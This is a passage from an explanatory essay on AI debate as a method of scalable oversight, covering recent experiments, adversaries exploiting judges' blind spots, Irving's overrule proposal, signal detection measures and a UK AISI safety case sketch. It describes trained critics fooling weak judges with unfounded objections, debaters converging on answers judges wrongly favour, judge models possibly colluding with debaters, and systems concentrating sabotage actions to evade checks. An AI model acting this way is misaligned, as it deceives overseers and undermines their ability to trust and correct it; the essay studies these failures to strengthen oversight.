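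So the judge in disagreement resolution does almost no judging, and its accuracy depends on the consultants. This works only if they are honest. Jiang and colleagues assume they are, and acknowledge that dishonest models would undermine both methods. Irving and colleagues made debate zero-sum because two AIs that gain by agreeing might agree on a lie. In Jiang and colleagues' tests with one pair of consultants, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge but lost by about 3 points with stronger ones.

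### A critic the judge can use

A judge that approves every answer may score well on accuracy, but a system in training learns nothing from its approval. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) therefore used macro-F1, a measure that penalises this. It scores how well the judge picks out right answers and how well it picks out wrong ones, then averages the two scores. If an AI gives 100 answers, 75 of them right, and the judge approves them all, the judge's accuracy is 75%. But it scores 86% on the right answers and 0% on the wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 43%.

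The researchers had one model propose an answer and a second, the critic, say whether it agreed. Each then argued for its position, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer argued for its own answer without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The judges could see the whole problem, and the researchers could check every answer automatically.

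| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +7.3 or +14.0 points, depending on the judge's instructions |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (could be chance) |

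In the three pairings that improved, the share of incorrect answers that the judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected correct answers about as often as before. This kind of improvement is more useful for training, because rewarding bad answers teaches the system to give more of them. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not produce the gain, so it did not come simply from having a second speaker.

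In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge also checked what the critic said. For instance, a judge might run the critic's example through the program instead of just noting that the critic disagreed. The judge gpt-oss-20B, by contrast, did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It seems to have treated the critic's opinion as a substitute for checking.

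The critic's advantage and the judge's checking were both present in three pairings and both missing in two, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Either could plausibly have mattered in the physics laboratory too. A layperson can check a claim that the velocity changes between steps if they accept the rule of motion. For the oxygen molecule, they could report only that one debater says "singlet" and the other "triplet".

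Further rounds of argument rarely changed the verdict, which was the same in 94–99% of cases whether the judge read the whole exchange or only the critic's first statement. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found that a reply from the solver helped a weakened judge. Training probably explains part of this difference. The critics in the May study had not trained against the judge, and they erred mostly by agreeing with bad answers. Trained critics learned to make up objections, which the solver can correct in its reply.

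### Debaters trained against the judge

The experiments described so far used debaters with no further training and told them which side to take. Kenton and colleagues (August 2026) trained their debaters over many rounds to win the judge's approval, which is how debate was designed to be used. The same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned to play both solver and critic, while the judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and each side's reward was its share of the votes. If six votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

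The judge could solve about 67% of the math test problems on its own. The solver started slightly below that and soon overtook it. To see how much a perfect judge would have helped, the researchers also trained a solver directly on the correct answers, and it reached 77.3%. With the imperfect judge, the solver peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one. Debate therefore closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between the imperfect judge and a perfect one, or about 45%.

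The critic's lasting benefit was stability. Only the solver trained without a critic got worse after its peak. During that solver's training, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A laboratory without an answer key would see only the rising reward, so it could not tell when to stop training such a solver. With a critic, it mattered much less when training stopped. Training took longer, though, partly because half of it was used to train the critic.

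Two other remedies, showing the judge two solutions side by side and making the solver lay out its work in numbered steps, gave worse results than no remedy at all. In early trials, neither debates that allowed a draw nor debates with a critic that could not learn did better than having no critic.

The experiment also suggests caution about results from debaters that were given instructions but not trained. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions, and others to attack whatever they saw. By the end of training the two behaved the same, because both got more reward when the judge rejected a solution. Solvers told to give wrong answers learned to ignore that instruction and solve the problems. Since the reward mattered more than the instructions in both cases, a debater that argues fairly without training may stop doing so once it is trained on a reward that depends on the verdict.

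Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a less favourable outcome. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with unfounded objections, and this got worse during training. Kenton and colleagues think the results differed partly because of the problems used. The model in the Wells experiment could already solve nearly all of its problems, and the judge could already assess most solutions, so there was little mathematics left to learn. Since the solutions were almost always correct, the critic could hardly win except by misleading the judge.

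The researchers' result depended on the word limit, since they expect debaters to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words for criticisms and replies, and reduced the reward in proportion to the number of words over the limit. The solver's original solution had no word limit, so it could contain a subtle error in the middle of a long calculation. The critic had at most 150 words to identify the error, explain it and persuade a weaker judge that it mattered.

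That favours errors that are easy to point out. In the ball example, 150 words are enough to explain why the path is straight. It would take much longer to explain to someone who has never heard of electron spin why the lowest state of an oxygen molecule is a triplet. Honest debaters in the iceberg debates had the same difficulty with their 250-character limit. A longer limit would give both sides the same extra room, and at 150 words the critics in Kenton and colleagues' experiment were already becoming more aggressive and occasionally dominating the game.

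## Outside adversaries who exploit what the judge gets wrong

So far, only the debaters have been trying to exploit the judge. Once the laboratory puts its physics system to use, there will also be customers, competitors and perhaps criminals who stand to gain from a wrong answer, and some of them will have their own AI systems. They never take part in a debate and only need to know which of the judges' mistakes the system has inherited.

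Irving and colleagues stated that debate does not address robustness to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has chosen or altered so that a system gets them wrong. They expected a safe system to need other methods alongside debate. They asked the narrower question of whether debate adds weaknesses beyond those that any method would have.

### Average and worst-case accuracy

Suppose the physics system is wrong on 2% of the questions people ordinarily ask. In 10,000 such questions it makes about 200 mistakes, scattered among homework, hobby projects and idle curiosity, and many do no harm. Its average accuracy is 98%. Its worst-case accuracy is how often it is right on the kind of question it handles worst, which could be zero if all the mistakes are on one kind of question.

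Now someone who knows about the blind spot sends in 50 questions inside it. The system gets every one wrong, yet its accuracy only drops from 98% to 97.5%. If an ordinary mistake costs $10 and each of these costs $100,000, the 200 ordinary mistakes cost $2,000 and the other 50 cost $5 million.

An adversary who doesn't know the blind spot can look for it. If they asked questions at random, they would find a mistake after 50 tries on average, and would have an 87% chance of finding at least one within 100 tries (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If the laboratory cut the error rate from 2% to 0.02%, the search would take about 5,000 tries on average, which is not many for an AI system. An adversary wouldn't need to search for the belief in curving balls, because psychologists described it in a 1980 publication.

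A judge's low error rate is less reassuring when an adversary, rather than chance, decides which questions come up. Fixing nine blind spots out of ten removes most of the danger from chance, but an adversary can still use the tenth. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, makes this point about the debaters, whose questions to the judge may fall mostly within the small fraction that people get wrong. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, gave an extreme example: an oracle correctly reports whether any given computer program will eventually stop, except that an opponent can falsify a tiny fraction of its answers. The opponent can falsify every answer that bears on the program under discussion, since those are a tiny fraction of all the oracle's answers.

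### A barrier in the wrong place

A company sells ore mills a curved chute that lies flat and carries heavy steel balls, with a gate at the end to hold them back. If the gate fails, a ball will shoot out at speed and travel in a straight line across a walkway, but the company has put its barrier where the ball would go if it kept curving. Moving the barrier to protect the walkway would cost money. The mill will buy the chute only if the laboratory's physics system approves the design.

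This drawing looks like a carefully designed chute to anyone who thinks that balls keep curving. They would probably worry more about a drawing with no barrier.

Even if both debaters can calculate where the ball will go, a debater who warns about the walkway will usually lose if 70% of judges still believe the ball will curve after hearing a good explanation. Training therefore teaches both debaters to approve the barrier. The winner gets +1 whether the question is about a marble or about a ball that could kill someone. The reward also doesn't change if the warning later turns out to be right, because the accident happens at the mill long after the judge has picked a winner.

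When the mill asks whether the barrier will work, the laboratory may use only the opening answer, which is yes. Running a full debate would not help if both debaters have learned to give that answer. The laboratory could order one of them to argue that the barrier will not work, and that debater would win about 300 debates out of 1,000. That side would still lose overall, but a laboratory that looked at how often each side won, and not only at which side won more, might decide to send an engineer.

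Knowing that lives are at stake might also make judges more cautious. A judge who is asked whether people should use the walkway could say no to be safe, even while doubting that the ball would go there. So the company has a reason to ask a narrower question, such as whether the barrier is in the path of an escaping ball.

### Questions, situations and forgeries

Choosing the question is the easiest attack, and the company doesn't have to say anything false. Students in the spiral-tube experiment did much better on the question about the water than on the one about the ball, so a company that could submit either would submit the one about the ball. The mill can partly protect itself by asking its own questions.

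That protection fails if the company has shaped the situation. For example, if it knows that the system would notice a misplaced barrier at the end of a straight chute, it can build a curved chute instead. Then even the mill's honest questions about escaping balls lead into the blind spot. If a person makes the final decision, the company can also shape the conditions under which they make it. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on Irving's post, pointed out that some causes of human error produce mostly random mistakes, while manipulation can produce mistakes in a direction that someone else has chosen.

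Or the company can plant false evidence, such as a forged report of a test in which every escaping ball hit the barrier. The rule that debaters cannot lie about what they reveal doesn't prevent this. If a debater quotes a webpage, the rule guarantees only that the page contains those words, and whoever wrote the page may have been lying. Similarly, in the game with the hidden photograph, a revealed pixel must match the photograph, but someone may have edited the photograph beforehand.

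How much a report is worth depends on how likely the company is to forge one. Say the judge starts at even odds that the barrier works. A working barrier would produce a good test report 80% of the time, and a faulty one would produce it 8% of the time by luck. After seeing a good report, the judge should be

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.08) ≈ 91%

sure that the barrier works. But suppose that a company with a faulty barrier and no lucky test forges a report half the time. Good reports then follow faulty barriers 54% of the time (0.08 + 0.92 × 0.5), and the judge should be only

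0.8 / (0.8 + 0.54) ≈ 60%

sure. A judge who ignores the possibility of forgery will be badly overconfident, even if both debaters quote the report accurately.

An adversary who forges evidence can deceive the debaters as well as the judge. If the adversary only picks a question the judge is likely to get wrong, an honest debater still knows the truth but has trouble convincing the judge. A good forgery may give the honest debater no reason to object. If the debater does suspect a forgery, it has to explain why the judge should disregard a test that confirms what the judge already believes.

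### Making blind spots harder to find

One proposed defence, security amplification, measures safety by how hard it is to find an input that makes a system behave badly, rather than by how many such inputs exist. The developers use the current system to build a slower, more careful one that is several times harder to attack. They then train a fast system to imitate the careful one, and repeat. If an attack takes 50 tries at first and each round makes it ten times harder, after six rounds it would take 50 million tries, compared with 350 if each round only added another 50.

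The proposal tries to do this by never showing any single reader the whole input. Suppose the system fails whenever it reads a certain phrase. The careful version gives each word to a separate copy of the system, and the copies answer questions about what their words mean. An adversary can no longer just send the phrase. They have to get the copies to produce it among themselves, and the copies vary their wording at random to make that difficult.

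In the chute example, one copy could read the drawing while another answered a general question about how things move when nothing pushes them sideways. The second copy would never see the curved tube that leads people to expect a curved path. But splitting up the question can't correct a mistaken intuition that remains in one of the pieces. If the second copy learned about motion from people who think that a ball moving in a curve keeps curving, it may still be wrong.

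When nobody can break an intuition down any further, the suggestion is to ask about many variants of the case and treat each answer as one piece of evidence. This might well have helped at the mill. If someone says that water leaves a curved tube in a straight line but a ball does not, the two answers conflict, which is a reason to look again before approving the chute. This isn't a reliable safeguard, because people can explain the conflict away, as some students in the spiral-tube experiment did.

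Splitting up inputs cannot make the system secure on its own. The system must already be fairly hard to attack, because the method relies on careful readers and fails if ordinary inputs often confuse them. At best, the method removes weaknesses that came from people and leaves any that training added. Even if the method worked, it would be hard to tell whether it had made the system more secure.

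### When the target is the judge's values

Dai's comment concerned questions with correct answers, but a similar difficulty arises with values. Some AI safety writers include it in what they call human safety problems. Image classifiers can fail on pictures unlike those they learned from, or on ones that someone has altered to fool them. People's moral judgment may have the same weaknesses. It may work in situations close to those people are used to and give almost arbitrary answers elsewhere.

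An AI system could exploit the judge's errors without meaning any harm. If it searches for whatever people like best, it may find something as hard to resist as a powerful addiction, or a moral argument that is very persuasive but wrong. It could also give people new powers faster than they can work out how to use them.

Other systems may shift people's views on purpose. Attackers have an advantage because they can easily measure whether a person has come to accept a view. Defenders have to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a clear test for that. Cutting people off from outside influence would block good arguments along with manipulation. Suppose the company wants people to accept a slightly higher risk of death in exchange for cheaper metal. Nobody can show by measurement that they are wrong to accept it. If the company persuades enough of the public, it also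 changes the views of the people from whom the laboratory will hire its next judges.

Human judges differ from image classifiers in that they can check their gut feelings by reasoning. Human reasoning has coped with environments very different from those in which it evolved, whereas image classifiers can fail on pictures almost identical to ones they get right. But reasoning and intuition can also go wrong together, especially when someone wants a particular conclusion. The students who invented a difference between liquids and solids used reasoning to defend their mistake, even though no one was trying to mislead them.

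### Whether other methods are any safer

A defender of debate can reply that every method that relies on human judgment has this weakness. Barnes and colleagues thought that a reward based on human evaluation would not work well for an AI with superhuman knowledge of physics, even if it works for today's systems. In an online discussion of the proposal by Irving and colleagues, one reader who shared the worry about debate said it applied to most methods that involve models of people. If the laboratory asked laypeople to rate answers without a debate, they would approve the misplaced barrier too, and no opponent would have tried to change their minds.

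The reply is right about where the error comes from, but methods can still differ in how they handle it. Suppose that after hearing the arguments, 80% of judges are right on ordinary questions, but 40% are right on the 2% of questions in a blind spot. One system copies the verdict of a judge picked at random. Another learns through debate to give whichever answer wins more often.

| | Average accuracy | Chance that an adversary's question succeeds |
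|---|---|---|
| Copies a random judge | 79% | 60% |
| Learns the winning answer | 98% | 100% |

Debate training makes the system far more accurate on average, but it also lets an adversary rely more on the mistakes that remain. Before training, an attacker fails four times in ten and may be noticed, whereas after training the system makes the same mistake every time. Any training that settles on the answer most people approve has the same effect.

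Debate may also leave an adversary fewer questions to exploit, because the adversary needs one that judges get wrong even after hearing a good argument for the truth. If debate can correct half of the answers that people get wrong at first, the adversary can exploit only the other half. Whether debate leaves a system safer than plain ratings would therefore depend on how many misconceptions judges still hold after a debate, which experiments on average accuracy don't measure.

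### A rival that learns from outcomes

An AI system that learned physics by predicting measurements would not make the judges' mistake about the ball. In its training data, balls would leave curved tubes in straight lines, and training would correct any other prediction. The company selling the chute might own such a system.

That would make blind spots much easier to find. Suppose the laboratory's system is wrong on 2% of yes-or-no questions and the rival on 1%, and they are never wrong on the same question. They disagree on 3% of questions, so an adversary who looks only at disagreements finds a mistake by the laboratory's system in two tries out of three, instead of one in 50. The laboratory could also use an outcome-trained system to find its own blind spots, if it had one and was willing to trust it over its judges.

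A rival with a less restricted system could also have a more general advantage. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that a debater may need extra ability because it has to argue for an answer as well as know it, and that training in a simulation could be much faster than asking people. But debate may also improve a system's answers, since looking for objections to one's own view is a good way to think. They add that people may not want answers that nobody can explain, and that waiting for safer systems would preserve most of the benefits if the delay is acceptable. The delay is harder to accept if someone else is already using a less restricted system against you. For example, if an AI defends a design for a particle accelerator with an argument that no physicist can follow, a laboratory that always refuses such designs is safer from deception, but it leaves them to competitors who accept them.

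This pressure may affect how much protection a laboratory builds in. Dai asked Irving how anyone would decide what share of wrong human answers a debate should be able to withstand, given that many questions have no known answers to check against. Irving replied that spending more on expert teams could sometimes help estimate this share. Otherwise, he suggested raising it until it began to prevent useful work and then lowering it slightly, which he admitted was not ideal. This method bases the level of protection on how much the developer can add without preventing useful work, and an adversary may be able to exploit more errors than that level covers.

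The rival's advantage has limits. A system can learn from measurements where a ball goes, but not what risk people ought to accept, and measurements that answer questions about the distant future come slowly. A rival also has to reach the laboratory's system, or the people who rely on it, before it can exploit them.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, is fairly hopeful that a system with the right goals would not necessarily be dangerous just because others can exploit it, especially if it could improve its own design and fix its weaknesses. That assumes it can recognise them. A physics system that has learned to call the barrier safe because people believe it is safe will not discover this flaw by asking those same people. FAR AI also considers what might happen if even superintelligent systems never become fully robust.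 They might constantly exploit one another, hold back for fear of retaliation, or agree to modify themselves so that none exploits the others.

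## Ways to limit the damage from judge error

A laboratory that wants to keep people as judges can try to improve their verdicts, or it can change the rules so that a wrong verdict does less harm. In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested four ways to improve verdicts if people turned out not to be good enough judges, each correcting a different fault: taking majority votes, selecting and training judges, giving them better instructions, and refusing questions that people cannot judge.

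### Improving the judges

A majority vote reduces random error but strengthens any mistake that most of the judges share. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a list of open research problems from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes the question of whether it would help to give more weight to confident verdicts, or to judges whose confidence has proved reliable. If one judge on a panel is right 90% of the time and the other four are right 60% of the time, all independently, the majority is right about 79% of the time, so it would be better to follow the strong judge alone. But weighting votes by how sure each judge feels may give more influence to a judge who firmly believes a false theory than to one who is only guessing.

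The judges could also talk before they vote. UK AISI notes that discussion can have an outsize effect on a group's accuracy. One person who knows the law of motion might convince the other four, which can't happen if they only vote, however the votes are counted. But four people who are sure that the ball curves might also talk the fifth out of the right answer. Giving judges more time should reduce skimming and muddle, but the laboratory then gets fewer verdicts to train on. Judges use their time best when they decide very easy and very hard questions quickly, presumably because further thought changes little in either case.

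Selecting and training judges helps when they lack skill or hold misconceptions the laboratory already knows about. The laboratory can ask every applicant about the C-shaped tube and hire only those who draw a straight line, but it can't screen for a misconception nobody has discovered. The more physics it requires of its judges, the closer it comes to needing physicists, whom it doesn't have.

Better instructions help judges who misunderstand the job, such as those who credit a debater for a moving argument even though the opponent has refuted a duller one from the same debater. They do little for a judge who understands the job but believes something false. A judge who wrongly believes that the ball curves will pick the debater who says so, even when told to pick the one who said the most useful true thing.

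Refusing questions deals with missing concepts, such as electron spin. The laboratory can also rule out whole subjects in advance. UK AISI's sketch of a safety argument for debate excludes questions that involve value judgments. It also suggests letting debaters block kinds of claim that people tend to get wrong. A debate about the tube might then have to proceed by calculation, with no appeal to which path looks natural. But debaters can block a kind of claim only if somebody already knows that people tend to get it wrong.

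### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

Irving's 2025 proposal is meant for errors that nobody has located. He treats the judge as a human oracle and assumes that its errors are rare. If *x* is a question drawn from some distribution *μ*, then

P(the human answer to *x* is wrong) ≤ *ε*

In this debate Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to defeat her argument. Bob has an extra power:

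1. Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions as rejected.
2. The rule may mark at most a fraction *ε* of all questions, measured by *μ*.
3. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the judge, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.
4. All other answers stand.

If the assumption is true, Bob's allowance for overruling the judge covers every question that people get wrong. An honest Bob can mark exactly those questions and give the right answers, so Alice in effect faces a judge who makes no errors. If she claims that the ball keeps curving and the dispute narrows to the first step outside the tube, Bob overrules the judge on that step and she loses.

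Bob can also use this power to overturn correct answers, so a true claim wins only if it still holds after losing some of its support. Irving states that when the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that is robust to an *ε*-fraction of errors.

Suppose *ε* is 1%. Alice defends a true claim about an unusual apparatus, and her case depends on judging that friction is small enough to ignore. Questions of this kind make up one in 10,000. Bob marks them, which uses a hundredth of his allowance, and reverses the answer, so Alice loses even though her claim is true.

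Now Alice has three separate derivations and wins if at least two hold. Each depends on its own family of questions, which makes up 0.6% of the total, and Bob can break a derivation only by changing the answers to its whole family. Breaking two would mean changing 1.2% of the answers, which is over his limit, so Alice wins.

The condition about rewriting the whole family is demanding. If a derivation collapses when half of its answers go against it, Bob can break one derivation by rewriting 0.3% of all answers, and all three by rewriting 0.9%. If a derivation needs every step, as is usual for long derivations in physics, rewriting a single answer breaks it. Three arguments therefore help Alice only if each is hard to break.

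The judges' mistakes also hurt an honest Alice. If they already misjudge one of the three families, Bob can rewrite a second family, which leaves her with one derivation out of three. To be safe, a true claim has to survive the judges' errors and Bob's rewriting combined, which can affect up to 2*ε* of the questions. With five such derivations, of which three must hold, she could lose one to the judges and one to Bob and still win. When she does lose, the laboratory should conclude only that her argument was too fragile, since her claim may still be true.

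Bob can't write down his rule because it has to cover every question anyone might ask. In Irving's solution, the organisers save a copy of Bob, as in cross-examination, after he has seen the question under debate. Whenever another question comes up, they ask this copy, called Cliff, whether to reject it, starting from the same saved state each time. To enforce the limit, they put random questions from *μ* to Cliff and count the rejections. Out of 1,000 questions, he should reject about 10 if he keeps to 1%, and about 30 if his actual rate is 3%. This test is easy to run because nobody needs to know the right answers.

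Cliff has to work out in advance which judgments will matter, which could be very hard. Irving considered building up Cliff's choices during the debate but didn't know how, partly because different branches of an argument can lead to overlapping questions. He was also unsure how much of the result would hold for debaters with limited computing power, who can mark only sets of errors they can describe efficiently. That may be less of a problem for errors that come from a misconception, which can be described as briefly as "anything leaving a curved path", than for a thousand unrelated mistakes, which may have no short description.

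### Choosing the allowance

Although Bob's rejections are easy to check, it is hard to check the judges, which was the point of Wei Dai's question to Irving about how to set *ε*. Judges can be tested on random questions with known answers. If they were wrong at least 1% of the time, they would have less than a 5% chance of getting 300 in a row right, so a perfect score is decent evidence that an *ε* of 1% is enough.

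For other questions, Irving's suggestion of using expert teams is only a partial answer. Suppose ordinary judges and an expert team disagree on 8 of 1,000 questions. If the experts are right about all of these, the judges' error rate looks like 0.8%. But if both groups share a misconception that makes them wrong on five more questions, the true rate is 1.3% and an allowance of 1% is too small. The comparison reveals only errors that more effort can remove. Irving's fallback, setting *ε* by what useful work allows, doesn't measure the errors.

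The other unsolved problem is whether *μ* should be the natural or the induced distribution of questions. If the natural distribution contains a million equally common physics questions and trained debaters use only 5,000 of them, or 0.5%, Bob can rewrite every answer that any debate depends on, and Alice can never win. Dai's example of an oracle with a tiny fraction of falsified answers has the same structure. Dai asked whether Bob chooses his rule after seeing the question, and in the version with Cliff, Bob does.

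If the laboratory measures errors on the induced distribution instead, Bob can overrule the judge on only 50 of the 5,000 questions. That gives Alice a fair chance, but the judges may be wrong far more than 1% of the time on questions that trained debaters choose. Irving points out that the laboratory can at least learn the induced distribution by observing the trained debaters, whereas it may not know the natural one. But the induced distribution shifts as the debaters learn, so an error rate measured one month may not hold the next. With either distribution, the laboratory still has to assume that the limit on errors holds.

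### Measuring how judges err

To measure judge error, the laboratory needs arguments whose flaws it knows but the judge does not. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains long worked solutions to hard questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Experts either confirmed that each solution was correct or identified what was wrong with it. A judge can then be asked whether a solution is flawed and what the flaw is. The second question is more informative, because a judge who rejects half of all solutions at random will reject about half of the flawed ones without finding any flaws.

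A clinician working alone found the marked error in 34% of 160 flawed answers to medical exam questions, while the best AI model found it in 80%. So even a judge with professional training may miss most of the errors in a field. But this was only one clinician, and Recchia and colleagues think several together might have done better. They had no human results for the science questions, which are the closest to the physics laboratory's questions.

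They also collected arguments about computer programs that reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Human experts identified the faulty reasoning in 26% of these, and the best model in 40%. Both people and models seem to find flaws more easily when the conclusion is wrong. A debater who reaches the right answer by bad reasoning might therefore often escape correction, and training would then reinforce that reasoning.

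The physics laboratory could test its judges by mixing solutions like these into its ordinary debates. The scores would probably overstate the judges' accuracy somewhat, because the flaws in this collection came from experts and ordinary models. Debaters trained against a judge may learn to make a different kind of error that the judge is less likely to notice.

A single accuracy figure also mixes up two things, how well judges tell true claims from false ones and how readily they accept claims of either sort. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates them. Imagine that every claim strikes the judge as more or less convincing, that true claims are more convincing on average, and that the judge accepts everything above a certain line. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the average true claim and the average false one, in standard deviations:

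*d*′ = *z*(share of true claims accepted) − *z*(share of false claims accepted)

Here *z* turns a share into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. For a judge who accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones,

*d*′ = 0.84 − (−0.25) ≈ 1.1

The position of the line is minus the average of the same two numbers, or −(0.84 − 0.25)/2 ≈ −0.3. A neutral judge would score 0, and the negative figure means that this one leans towards accepting. Compare three judges who see equal numbers of true and false claims:

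| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy | *d*′ | Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 80% | 40% | 70% | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| Strict judge | 60% | 20% | 70% | 1.1 | +0.3 |
| Judge with a misconception | 40% | 80% | 30% | −1.1 | −0.3 |

The lenient and the strict judge are equally skilled and accurate, but the strict one approves half as many false claims and so rewards lying half as often. The laboratory might be able to make the lenient judge stricter with better instructions, for example to accept a claim only if its defender has answered every objection. Raising sensitivity (*d*′) takes better judges or clearer arguments. The judge with a misconception has negative sensitivity, so being stricter would only make them reject more true claims along with the false ones. The laboratory has to calculate *d*′ separately for each kind of question, because an average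 over all of physics could hide a negative value for curved paths.

Meta-*d*′ measures, on the same scale as *d*′, how well a judge's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. If *d*′ is 1.1 and meta-*d*′ is only 0.5, the judge's confidence is a poor guide to which verdicts are right, and the laboratory should be wary of using it to weight votes.

### What a safety case has to assume

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UK AISI sketched one for a system that a company trains by debate and then uses internally for AI research. The sketch assumes that the judges' random errors average out over training. It also requires limits on systematic error. The human judges' decisions must be close enough to the truth, and the model that imitates them in most training games must match their decisions closely enough.

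Trial debates could provide evidence for the first limit. In mathematics, researchers can compare verdicts with known answers, though judges who do well in mathematics may do worse in other fields. In those fields, researchers can test judges for known biases, but not for unknown ones. UK AISI also says that it is hard to know how low systematic error needs to be. As for the second limit, the imitating model might deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. The model doesn't need to be superhuman, so developers might be able to show that it is too weak to do so, though this may not work for more capable judge models.

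Irving says the first limit comes before everything else because debate is a shortcut for judging every branch of an argument. If people are so biased that judging every branch would give a wrong answer, even a perfect shortcut will give the same wrong answer. He is particularly concerned about organisations that plan to automate safety research, because "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work."

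UK AISI chose AI research for its sketch partly because it expected people to be less biased there, at least by morals and emotions. Bowkis and colleagues argue that many alignment research tasks lack clear criteria and that human judgment on them is systematically flawed. If they are right, excluding questions about values removes only some of the bias. The company would also have to keep the system away from loosely defined research questions, which may be the ones the company most wants answered.

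The sketch allows for some errors in the system. It assumes that each remaining error does as much harm as possible, so safety depends on whether the system could make enough of them to matter. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in a run, one in 1,000 is bad on average, and sabotaging a piece of research takes ten bad actions. If the bad actions are independent, about one run in ten million will contain ten or more. But a system that could concentrate its bad actions in certain runs could take ten in every tenth run with the same average. UK AISI would reset the system after each run so that errors can't build up across runs, but it recognises that copies of the same system might coordinate anyway.

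It would also put each finished research paper through several debates and use the paper only if it passes all of them. If judges overlook a flaw 30% of the time at random, the flaw has about a 0.2% chance of getting through five debates. But a flaw that fits a misconception the judges share will get through all five. The whole argument applies only where a few mistakes can't do much damage, which rules out uses such as approving the ore mill's barrier. UK AISI doesn't think current techniques make the argument strong.

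Irving has since helped found Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in 2026 under the name Sequent. One of its aims is to prove that, under stated assumptions about training, methods like debate lead to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour. Such a proof would help show that training reaches honest play, but honest play leads to true answers only if the judges are good enough. Irving also hopes for more debate experiments with people, because he thinks most of those since the "Thinking Physics" debates were too weak to detect obfuscated arguments.

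### Accepting only what passes enough checks

A September 2026 paper drops the second debater and builds the judge's mistakes into the arithmetic. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider a person who has to decide whether to accept a claim from a single AI. The person asks for details and checks them. One failed check means rejection, and so does running out of time. The chance that a false claim passes a check is at most

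*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

where *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person does the check correctly, and *c* is the lowest chance that they do it correctly. The formula allows for the worst case, in which every botched check passes. The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by *q̄*. If the person accepts only when the evidence reaches 20, they will accept a false claim at most 5% of the time, whatever the AI says.

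In the main example, an AI claims that a conference schedule meets all 100 requirements, such as never putting a speaker in two rooms at once. A person checks requirements at random. If the schedule breaks just one, a correct check misses the problem 99% of the time. With *c* at 90%, *q̄* is 0.991, and the person needs more than 300 passed checks in a row to reach 20.

Each check is also a chance to reject a good schedule by mistake. If the AI always supplies what the person needs, the guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule is *c* raised to the number of checks. With *c* at 0.9 and 300 checks, that is practically zero. To be sure of accepting 90% of good schedules, the person could get no more than about three checks in 10,000 wrong.

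Checks that catch more errors make the method practical. For example, a quick test can check whether two large tables of numbers were multiplied correctly, and each use exposes a wrong result at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if people do the test correctly about 99% of the time, five tests would let through at most 3.3% of wrong results and accept at least 91% of right ones. Redoing the whole multiplication by hand would let through up to 6.2% of wrong results, because it is easy to make a mistake in a long calculation. These figures depend on assumptions about how hard each task is for a person. With a lower assumed difficulty, redoing the multiplication would also meet the target of letting through at most 5% of wrong results.

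A systematic error on even one check can void the guarantee. The value of *c* has to hold at every point in the conversation, even against an AI that words its answers to make the check harder, so an average success rate across people or tasks is not enough. If the person could be asked to check the ball's first step outside the tube, and always gets that wrong, then *c* is 0, *q̄* is 1, and no number of passed checks counts as evidence. The laboratory would have to remove that check, or find a way for the person to do it reliably, before the guarantee applied.

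No one has tested whether people can do such checks reliably. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model questioned another, but without the prescribed checks or the acceptance rule. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's right first answers and 15% of its wrong ones without any revision (a *d*′ of about 1.5). On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the right ones and 32% of the wrong ones (a *d*′ of about −0.2), though a difference that small could be due to chance.

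A proposed trial with human judges would have every group review the same claims in the same total time. One group would judge each claim as a whole, a second would make small checks using evidence provided in advance, and a third would make the same small checks but ask the AI for the evidence. Researchers would record each check as well as the verdict, to see whether people accept false claims because the AI withheld evidence or because they misjudged the evidence they saw.

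## Formal proof in place of human judgment

A person still has to answer the last small question in a debate, even if judges vote, are better trained, or can be overruled by one debater. If that question is a matter of pure deduction, a computer can answer it instead, using a proof checker like those mathematicians have. The case for using proof checkers as judges is strongest for long arguments about things people don't understand, because human judgment is weakest there.

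### A lemma the judge cannot read

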